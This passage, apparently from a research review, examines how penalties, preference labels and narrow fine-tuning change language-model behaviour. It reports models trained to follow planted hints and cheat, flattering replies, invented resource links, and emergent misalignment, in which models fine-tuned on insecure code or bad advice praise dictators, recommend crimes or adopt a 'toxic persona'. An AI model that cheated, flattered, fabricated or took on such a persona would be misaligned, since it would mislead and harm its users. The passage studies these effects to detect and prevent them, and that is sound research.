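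They trace much of this to good searches in failed attempts. They counted the first search of a failed attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as the first search of a successful one. Few were correct at the start of training, but by step 140 about 60% were. GRPO was then rewarding a query in one attempt and penalising nearly the same query in another. In principle the two updates largely cancel when the text is identical, but here they didn't cancel enough. The first query lost probability faster than the rest of the response, and eventually the models began their responses with random tokens. The retrieved documents also contributed, because they were unlike the model's own writing. Such text lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next, and improbable tokens receive larger updates.

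The proposed fix adds a term to the loss that applies only to responses that score at or above the average. If an update makes an action in one of these responses less likely, such as a query or an answer, the term counteracts the drop for the tokens that lost probability. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse by about 20 steps, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.480 with the fix, compared with 0.350 for the best version that ordinary GRPO had reached before collapsing.

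Training stays stable when the probability of correct responses is kept from falling, which is good evidence that the fall is part of the collapse. It is weaker evidence about what causes the fall, because the fix doesn't specifically target good searches in failed attempts. Proximal Policy Optimization stays comparatively stable on the same tasks. It scores tokens separately, so it can penalise a bad answer without penalising the good search that preceded it. But it also differs from GRPO in other ways, which could explain its stability.

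Feedback on a final answer can also change the reasoning a model writes before it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model trained to give safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too, even if the grader never sees that reasoning.

### Training on penalties alone

A model trained only with penalties on whole responses improved at mathematics, which suggests that such penalties do not seriously harm the correct content in those responses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, several versions of which were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. One version learned only from its correct answers, which made every token in them more likely. Another learned only from its wrong answers, which made every token in them less likely.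 The table gives the percentage of problems that each version solved in one attempt, and at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
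| Penalties, plus rewards at a tenth of the strength | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone produced nearly all of the improvement in first-attempt accuracy and preserved the variety of the model's solutions. With 256 attempts, the version trained only on rewards solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model, because it had concentrated on the solutions that happened to succeed early in training. The AIME results in the last column are less reliable because that set has only 30 problems. In the sorting example, repeated rewards for the built-in sort may discourage a correct but unusual method, such as the heap, more than an occasional penalty would.

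Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the slope 1 − p, where p is the probability of the penalised token. This slope is tiny for the grammar, notation and routine algebra that make up most of a wrong answer, because p is close to 1 for those tokens. Any probability a penalised token loses is shared among the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities, which is an improvement if those alternatives are mostly good. Once the model stops giving wrong answers to a problem, the penalties for that problem also stop.

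Ren's toy experiment had the opposite result, with added penalties making predictions more peaked and rewards alone making them flatter. The difference probably comes from the source of the text. Ren used random sequences, most of them improbable. Rewarding improbable text spreads probability out, and penalising it shifts probability back towards outputs that were already likely. Zhu and colleagues used text the model had just written, most of which it already rated as probable, so rewards concentrated probability and penalties spread it out.

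Penalties alone therefore seem to preserve correct behaviour when the responses are fresh samples from the current model, when the model already has good alternatives, and when training doesn't go on too long. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before this training, and they say that a weaker model might behave differently. Performance also declined after several hundred steps of training with penalties alone, but adding back the rewards at a tenth of their strength prevented this.

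The sorting model would probably meet the first two conditions, since it already knows how to write a clean function. But the evidence comes from mathematics, where the benchmarks measure the same ability that the penalty is meant to correct. A correct step in a wrong answer usually appears in right answers too, and a model that lost it would score worse. These benchmarks would not detect a loss of useful comments or a new reluctance to mention ethnic groups.

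Penalising nearly correct answers may also be useful because a model can learn more from them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. These resemble the answers that Deng and colleagues found most likely to hold back correct ones when penalised. A near miss shows more precisely where the mistake is, but penalising the whole answer also penalises more correct content.

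### Penalties on stored text

Other methods penalise text from a fixed collection, whether or not the model would still write it. Two examples are unlikelihood loss, which trains the model to raise log(1 − p) for each token of a bad passage, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards and lowers log p. The two methods treat routine tokens very differently. The table gives the average downward push on a token's score each time training reaches that position, for a penalty of unit strength. For the model's own samples, the push of 1 − p occurs only when the model picks the token, which happens with probability p.

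| Method | Token with probability 0.99 | Probability 0.50 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the model's own samples | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Unlikelihood loss on stored text | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent on stored text | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Penalties on fresh samples put little pressure on routine syntax or on text that has already become rare. Unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on the tokens with the highest probability, such as the colon after a function header. Gradient ascent puts little pressure on the colon, but it keeps penalising a slur that the model has already stopped producing, and the squeezing effect is worst in that case.

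In an early comparison, unlikelihood loss did the damage one would expect from the table. For *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch, using automatic scores for each sentence or line of the training text. They trained some models to avoid toxic language and others to write Python that follows PEP8, a style guide covering matters such as spacing and line length. A line that breaks PEP8 usually still works, so this task is close to the sorting example. The team compared unlikelihood loss with two gentler methods, filtering and conditional training. Filtering discards whole documents with poor scores. Conditional training keeps everything but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, and users then start the trained model from the "good" marker.

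Unlikelihood loss greatly reduced toxicity and held up best when another model searched for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. But the resulting model was very poor at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On Python, unlikelihood loss improved style only slightly and scored lowest of any method on HumanEval, which checks whether programs work. The ability to write working code suffered even though the penalties applied only to the offending lines rather than to whole responses. Even a badly spaced line is mostly correct code, so penalising the line also penalises the correct code in it.

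Conditional training did better, cutting the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and slightly exceeding ordinary training on LAMBADA. Results on code were less favourable. Filtering improved style the most and was the only method to match ordinary training on HumanEval, but only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Korbak and colleagues also found that using the feedback throughout pretraining worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, even when the fine-tuning covered half of the training text. These models are tiny by current standards, and large pretrained models may withstand penalties better.

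Penalising stored text may also teach it to the model, because a model has to recognise a passage to make it less likely. An experiment with Pythia-160M, another small open model, tested whether text learned this way can appear in another context. The training used DPO to penalise 2,560 made-up passwords whenever they followed the word "regular", then taught the model to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse". The remaining 5% appeared only as text to avoid, but after "reverse" the model came to give their tokens about 13% more probability than guessing would.

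The effect was consistent over eight runs but small, and the set-up favoured it. It occurred only in some models and only with half of the network frozen, and the 13% is the highest value reached during training. It would matter most for secrets such as passwords. A model has usually learned many slurs in pretraining, so a penalty would teach it little more about them. The experiment is still a reason to doubt that a model no longer contains a text just because it has stopped producing it.

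### Unlearning and durable suppression

Developers use gradient ascent for "unlearning", which means trying to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a finished model. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods, measuring both the unwanted behaviour and the abilities surrounding it. They first taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt contained a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher favours answer E, the models gave the hinted answer even though it was wrong. The other methods then trained on 1,000 questions with hints, while gradient ascent penalised the original cheating examples and trained normally on questions without hints.

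A model counts as cheating if it answers a question correctly without the hint but switches to the planted answer with it. All figures are percentages.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B: cheats | Correct with hint | Correct without | Qwen3-4B: cheats | Correct with hint | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 70.3 | 14.0 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 9.7 | 46.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 31.8 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 39.5 |
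| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 51.1 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 25.1 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest cheating rate in the table, but the model could then answer only about one hinted question in 150. The penalised examples contained much sound reasoning along with the cheating, and the model stopped giving usable answers of any kind when it saw a hint. A developer who measured only cheating would have called this the best result. On the larger model, gradient ascent preserved accuracy on ordinary questions but left most of the cheating.

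GRPO worked on the larger model but failed badly on the smaller one. When nearly all the responses in a group cheat, GRPO has almost nothing to compare. He and colleagues then ran a short round of supervised fine-tuning first, so that some responses were honest from the start, and GRPO cut the smaller model's cheating to 1.3%. The smaller model's accuracy without hints was then 40.8%, below the 47.4% from supervised fine-tuning alone. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on the model finding an alternative to cheating by itself, because the training examples show the right answer to a hinted question.

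PEARL, the team's own method, is a variant of GRPO that starts some responses partway through a recorded cheating attempt. The model continues from there, and the score and the update apply only to the continuation. The model thus practises recovering from a bad start, and training does not penalise the recorded text, including any sound reasoning in it.

To test how easily the cheating came back, He and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected models on 2,000 of the original cheating examples. On GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rate rose to 21.8% after PEARL, against 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 36.3% after GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, the correction from supervised fine-tuning lasted better than PEARL's. Training on 6,000 harmless, unrelated reasoning examples also brought back some of the cheating. On GPT-OSS-20B, the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning,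 and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the one corrected with PEARL.

PEARL had a clearer advantage when the fault had no single trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it gave harmful answers to 29.5% of a set of unrelated questions, a case of emergent misalignment. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety data reduced this to 3.8%, while a short round of the same fine-tuning followed by PEARL reduced it to 1.0%. They then trained both corrected models on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. The rate rose to 14.8% after supervised fine-tuning alone but stayed below 2% after PEARL. PEARL also left the model's accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions at 53.3%, close to the original model's 55.2%.

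## Experiments on which property a label teaches

Even marking only the insulting comment doesn't specify what was wrong with it. The table shows what would go wrong if training taught the model to avoid a property other than bigotry.

| Property taken as the fault | Acceptable response it would penalise | Bigoted response it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions an ethnic group | A script that tabulates census data by ethnicity | An insult that relies on a stereotype and names nobody |
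| Informal tone | "Quick and dirty, but it works" | Contempt in formal prose |
| Comment in code | A note explaining the sort order | An insult used as a variable name |
| Length | A thorough answer with examples | A single slur |

It is impossible to tell from one label which of these properties it teaches, but a large set of labels can show this if it includes responses that have some of the properties without the others, such as polite comments that raters approved.

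### How correlation decides

Training adjusts a reward model until its scores predict many raters' labels. Any property that improves the prediction gains influence over the scores, whether or not raters cared about it. Suppose raters penalised 100 responses for bigotry and approved 100 others. Of the penalised responses, 90 mention an ethnic group, because bigoted comments usually name their target, while only 10 of the approved ones do. A rule that penalises every mention of the group would agree with 180 of the 200 labels, although no rater objected to a mention.

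A rule that detected bigotry perfectly would agree with all 200 labels. It would differ from the cruder rule on only 20 responses, the 10 respectful mentions and the 10 insults that name nobody. One simple kind of reward model adds up a weight for each property of a response. If all the weights start at zero, the first training step adds 40 units of penalty to "mentions the group" for every 50 it adds to "is bigoted". Further training puts a larger share of the penalty on "is bigoted", because the model still predicts the labels of those 20 responses badly.

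Contempt is harder to recognise than a name, however, and if the reward model detects it imperfectly, more labels of the same kind will not remove the bias. Suppose the model detects contempt in 80 of the penalised responses and, mistakenly, in 20 of the approved ones, and that these errors are independent of whether the response mentions the group. A response that mentions the group and has no detected contempt then has odds of 90/10 × 20/80, or 9 to 4, of having been penalised, which is a probability of 69%. For a response with detected contempt and no mention, the probability is 31%. The best possible predictor of these labels therefore scores a respectful sentence about the group below an insult that avoids naming it.

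Reinforcement learning can turn a modest bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training that balances reward against drift from the starting model. Under the ideal balance, the probability of each response is proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets how strongly training resists drift. They treat the reward as a sum with one term for each property, which assumes that the properties are independent. A property that merely correlates with the labels adds a term like any other. If mentioning the group costs 0.4 points of reward and β is 0.1, a response that mentions it becomes about 55 times less likely relative to an equally good one that doesn't.

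### What real labels reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets to find out which properties real labels favour, without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted the two responses in each pair into embeddings and subtracted one from the other. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each difference using a few features, typically about four from a list of 32. A language model read examples of each feature and described it in words. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when the difference in length is held fixed.

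| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

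The preferences recorded in the datasets often conflict. Voters on Reddit and LMArena favour informal language, but raters in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, disliked it more than any other feature that Movva and colleagues compared. Developers commonly mix such datasets, and so train on contradictory labels.

The result for sustainability closely resembles the sorting example. The team read the responses and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so the raters were apparently penalising irrelevance. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the Community Alignment raters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. But a reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even when it is relevant.

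The features capture much, but far from all, of what is predictable about the labels. They predicted labels with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model that read the full text scored 0.766. For the Community Alignment raters who wrote down their reasons, at least one active feature matched the written reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the method can only find preferences about properties that differ within pairs. The team also removed coding and mathematics prompts because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the results don't cover comments in code.

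These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature caused the raters' choices. They tested one directly by reversing the labels of up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer, then training a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The original labels had evidently taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing them changed accuracy on other subjects by no more than the margin of error.

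*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined how training on a dataset changes a reward model. It compared two small open reward models, only one of which had been trained on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 were possible distractions, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated each feature's "feature imprint", which is how many points of reward it adds when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

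The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without HH-RLHF training and 2.09 in the model with it, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first model and 0.81 in the second. Training on the labels moved the reward towards harmlessness, as intended, but the imprint of eloquence was still almost 40% as large as that of harmlessness.

In 26% of pairs, the reward model still preferred the response that the human had rejected, even after training on HH-RLHF. In 8% of pairs, the model without this training had agreed with the human and the trained one did not. Some of these failures probably come from unclear labels, because GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human in only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, compared with 86% of those that both got right. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. A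 label on such a pair teaches the reward model little about either property, so other differences between the responses have more influence.

Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive sentiment clearly predicted which pairs would flip, and they raised the odds by 12 or 13%. Even with this test, the regression can attribute the effect of a property missing from the list of 19 to one that is listed. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for some features also differed from those of other models.

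### Changing one property at a time

Properties that usually occur together are hard to separate with regression. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead rewrote responses to increase one property at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each property, people and reward models chose between the two versions of 100 responses. On average, having more of the property correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Across all five properties, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons.

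The labels behind these reward models explain part of the gap. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had the property in question, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time for lists and 54.4% for jargon. Yet the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the comparisons about jargon and only about 15% of those about lists, because people liked the lists too. The larger imbalance came with less disagreement, so imbalance in the labels is not the whole cause. Showing that a strong preference for a property is a mistake also requires checking what people prefer. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version loses, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

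That remedy requires a list of the properties to ignore. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to avoid needing such a list. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to name the qualities that ought to matter for a question, such as accuracy, and to rewrite answers so that one of those qualities is better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns to give equal scores to pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question. Since neither answer addresses that question, differences in length or formatting should not affect the score.

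With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome raised average accuracy on the RewardBench test from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier robust-training method, reached 82.5%. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of irrelevant change in reWordBench, which include paraphrases, odd punctuation and stray code or comments. But training to ignore irrelevant properties left most of the sensitivity to them in place, since Crome's accuracy on reWordBench was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM.

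The tie labels would also be risky for the sorting example. A bigoted answer is still bigoted when the question changes, so labelling it equal to a clean one would train the reward model to ignore bigotry. Crome's accuracy on safety questions still rose from 77.5% to 87.1%, perhaps because the rewritten pairs outweighed this effect. If the language model failed to name a fault, there would be no such pairs to offset the tie labels for that fault.

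### Text by and about minority groups

Two teams had already measured the harm that the InstructGPT paper warned about in 2021. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, all based on a dataset of online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on harmless tweets. With one method, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it writes, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

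Detoxification also made the models worse at African-American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap with white-aligned English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With another steering method at its strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations of African-American English prompts as worse, and said the continuations tended to change the subject.

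Xu and colleagues trace the damage to two faults in the labelled data. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones, and better raters could correct those errors. The second fault would remain even if every label were right. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of minority groups are more common in toxic text, as mentions of the group are in the example with 90 and 10 responses.

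Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they removed toxic documents before training. They scored web pages with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the pages that remained. The strictest filter kept 22% of the pages, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Having less data may explain some of this decline, but the decline was uneven. An unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions of it worsened the most.

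The same classifier overestimated the remaining toxicity. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored as probably toxic. Human raters judged that, after strong detoxification, most of the highest-scoring outputs were not toxic. A developer who kept lowering the score would increasingly have been removing harmless mentions of gay people.

These were small models, and the methods adjusted or filtered text instead of using RLHF. Later work found related biases in the reward models that RLHF depends on. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, report that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on mainstream white English, and often gave the African American Language texts lower scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and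 Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. One model gave "love" 4.34, "killers" −9.31 and "blacks" −9.25. The reward models also gave low scores to references to Black people, Jews and gay people in longer answers.

Christian and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness, though they didn't trace it to particular labels. The noun "blacks" is often derogatory, so its low score could partly reflect tone. Movva and colleagues also question whether scores for such an artificial prompt carry over to ordinary requests.

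### From labels to behaviour

A language model may not learn every property its labels favour. It may rarely produce the property before training, or weights shared with other behaviour may change the property in a different way. Measuring labels or reward models can show what training will reward, but predictions of what the model will learn must be checked against a trained model. Bhalla and colleagues, who work mainly at Goodfire, ran this check on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs.

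The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and predicted that DPO would make those features more common in the model's own writing. They then compared the model's responses before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much features changed in general, and 58% for features tied to a particular kind of prompt. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt are more useful for judging side effects, because labels that favour refusals overall could teach either caution with dangerous requests or over-refusal of harmless ones. They are also harder to make, since a single kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, as did the training data, so neither figure shows how well the predictions hold in unfamiliar contexts.

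In some cases the labels taught a property that only resembled the intended one. Preferred answers to questions about sensitive subjects often contained links to resources. After training, the model included many more links, and according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, these links were almost always invented. The labels also favoured flattering replies to nonsensical physics questions. The trained model praised users who asked such questions, but its scores on general tests of flattery hardly moved. A developer relying only on the general tests would have missed the change, though the labels alone might have led them to expect a broader one.

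Removing the responsible labels doesn't always remove the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in which the preferred response was questionable fan fiction, and filtered them out by searching for telltale patterns. DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. Their explanation is that the model had already seen many similar stories during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO strengthened the habit through related examples that the filter had left in.

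## Experiments in which narrow fine-tuning changes broad behaviour

The flattery that Bhalla and colleagues traced to preference labels was mostly confined to answers to nonsensical physics questions. In other experiments, training on one narrow kind of bad output changed models' behaviour on unrelated subjects. The experiment that gave emergent misalignment its name also used flawed Python code.

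### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excluded gibberish.

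The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives it as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team behind the experiment had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the team picked the eight afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the fairer figure. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers. A model trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

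Betley and colleagues also trained a model on secure answers to the same prompts. It showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In another control, they kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the prompts so that users asked for vulnerable code for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

Training raised the probability of the same answer tokens in the security-course control as in the original experiment, and only the requests differed. The assistant harmed a user who trusted it in the original, but did what the user asked in the control. Marking the vulnerable lines, however precisely, would not have distinguished the two. The insult in the sorting script is ambiguous in the same way, since a programmer might have asked for the identical comment to test a moderation filter.

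The control has not worked as cleanly in smaller models. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the insecure code and on the same code for a course, and collected 400 answers from each resulting model. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the course version, the reverse of the expected result. In a finer measurement, Nadaf calculated how the first training step on each dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. As expected, the insecure code produced the larger change on 69% of groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the change common to both datasets.

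Stating a purpose for harmful training examples may also limit how much they change a model's broader behaviour, without preventing the model from learning the harmful content. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), models fine-tuned on vulnerable code surrounded by warnings not to use it produced such code about as often as models trained on it without warnings.

### Misaligned personas

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposes an explanation for why a model fine-tuned on insecure code may also praise dictators. In this account, the model learns to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones, because pretraining text includes their speech. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because this makes bad code more likely, which reduces the training loss. The same character also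 gives criminal advice and makes threats.

OpenAI researchers showed that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment in subjects other than code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example in which a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

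Wang and colleagues got the same kind of result with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A grader rewarded wrong answers in one subject, and its only feedback was a number. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training on a rater's marks, and it shows that a model can learn a broad property from scores that contain no description of it. In some of its reasoning, the trained model referred to itself as a "bad boy persona".

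The team used a sparse autoencoder to find the characters inside GPT-4o, the same kind of tool that Bhalla and colleagues used on preference data. It split the activity in the middle of the network into 2.1 million features. The team selected 1,000 that had become more active after training on wrong answers, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. Ten had especially strong effects, and the team named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the model trained on bad legal advice.

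The broad change in behaviour involves more than a single evil character. Several of the ten features represent sarcasm, and adding the toxic persona made illegal recommendations more common without making the model less accurate about facts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that bad training data also strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in other models. But most of the 200 features with the largest changes in each direction had no obvious connection with alignment.

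Nadaf tested whether such a structure causes the spread. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the 14-billion-parameter model on identical text attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a careful one, and recorded the directions in which its internal activity differed. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. The blocked model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained on. This is strong evidence that the narrow and broad faults used the same components, so it may be hard to remove one without the other.

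Other researchers explain the broad misalignment differently. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning removes inhibitions and returns the model to something like its state before safety training. Wang and colleagues have evidence against a simple form of this idea, because a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the standard version. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest instead that the model loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, which could happen alongside a stronger toxic persona.

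### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that a narrow solution exists, in which a model trained only on bad medical advice learns to give such advice and changes in no other way. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that this solution was obtained by adding KL regularisation, a penalty on drift from a reference model. The penalty discourages changes to other behaviour, which the loss on the medical examples does not.

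For a weight change of a given size, the narrow solution fitted the training examples less well than the general solution. It was also less robust when the researchers disturbed the model. The difference in fit matters because gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its slope. Suppose a unit step in one direction strengthens a reckless character and lowers the loss by 2, while a unit step in a perpendicular direction affects only medical advice and lowers the loss by 1. Gradient descent then goes twice as far in the general direction, and each unit of that movement lowers the loss by twice as much. Four-fifths of the improvement therefore comes from the reckless character, even though every training example is about medicine.

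Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggested that the training method adds to this preference. Betley and colleagues had used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. The adapter's rank limits how complicated a change it can learn. Cundy reasoned that an adapter of very low rank would learn little, one of high rank could learn insecure coding as a separate skill, and one of intermediate rank would have to amplify a character the model already had.

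Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model at 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, as the limited-capacity hypothesis predicts. But the overall rate was only about 2%, most of it came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. Other results also count against limited capacity as the main cause. Puri and Prakash report that earlier researchers produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter. They also found a similar spread of harmful preferences when they trained all of a reward model's weights.

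Puri and Prakash found the same spread when they trained reward models on preference labels. They trained a strong open reward model based on Llama on 1,000 pairs of medical answers labelled to favour the harmful one, then tested it on pairs from eight subjects, including law, sport and personal relationships. The original model never scored the harmful answer higher. The retrained model did so 87.6% of the time, although its overall score on the RewardBench 2 test fell only from 83.8% to 78.5%.

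The control training also weakened the reward model's judgement of harm, even though none of its labels favoured a harmful answer. Both answers in each of its 1,000 medical pairs were sound, and the label favoured the politer one. The trained model scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3.

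Puri and Prakash also used the pairs that favoured harmful medical advice to train the underlying Llama chat model with DPO. After training, the model gave the harmful answer the higher probability in 66.8% of test pairs, up from 24.8%. Yet none of its 800 answers to Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions was misaligned. Narrow training can therefore change a model's probabilities on other subjects before its written answers noticeably change.

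### Model size, subject and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest test of how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters on secure and on insecure code, using two random seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times. One opening was about what the model would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

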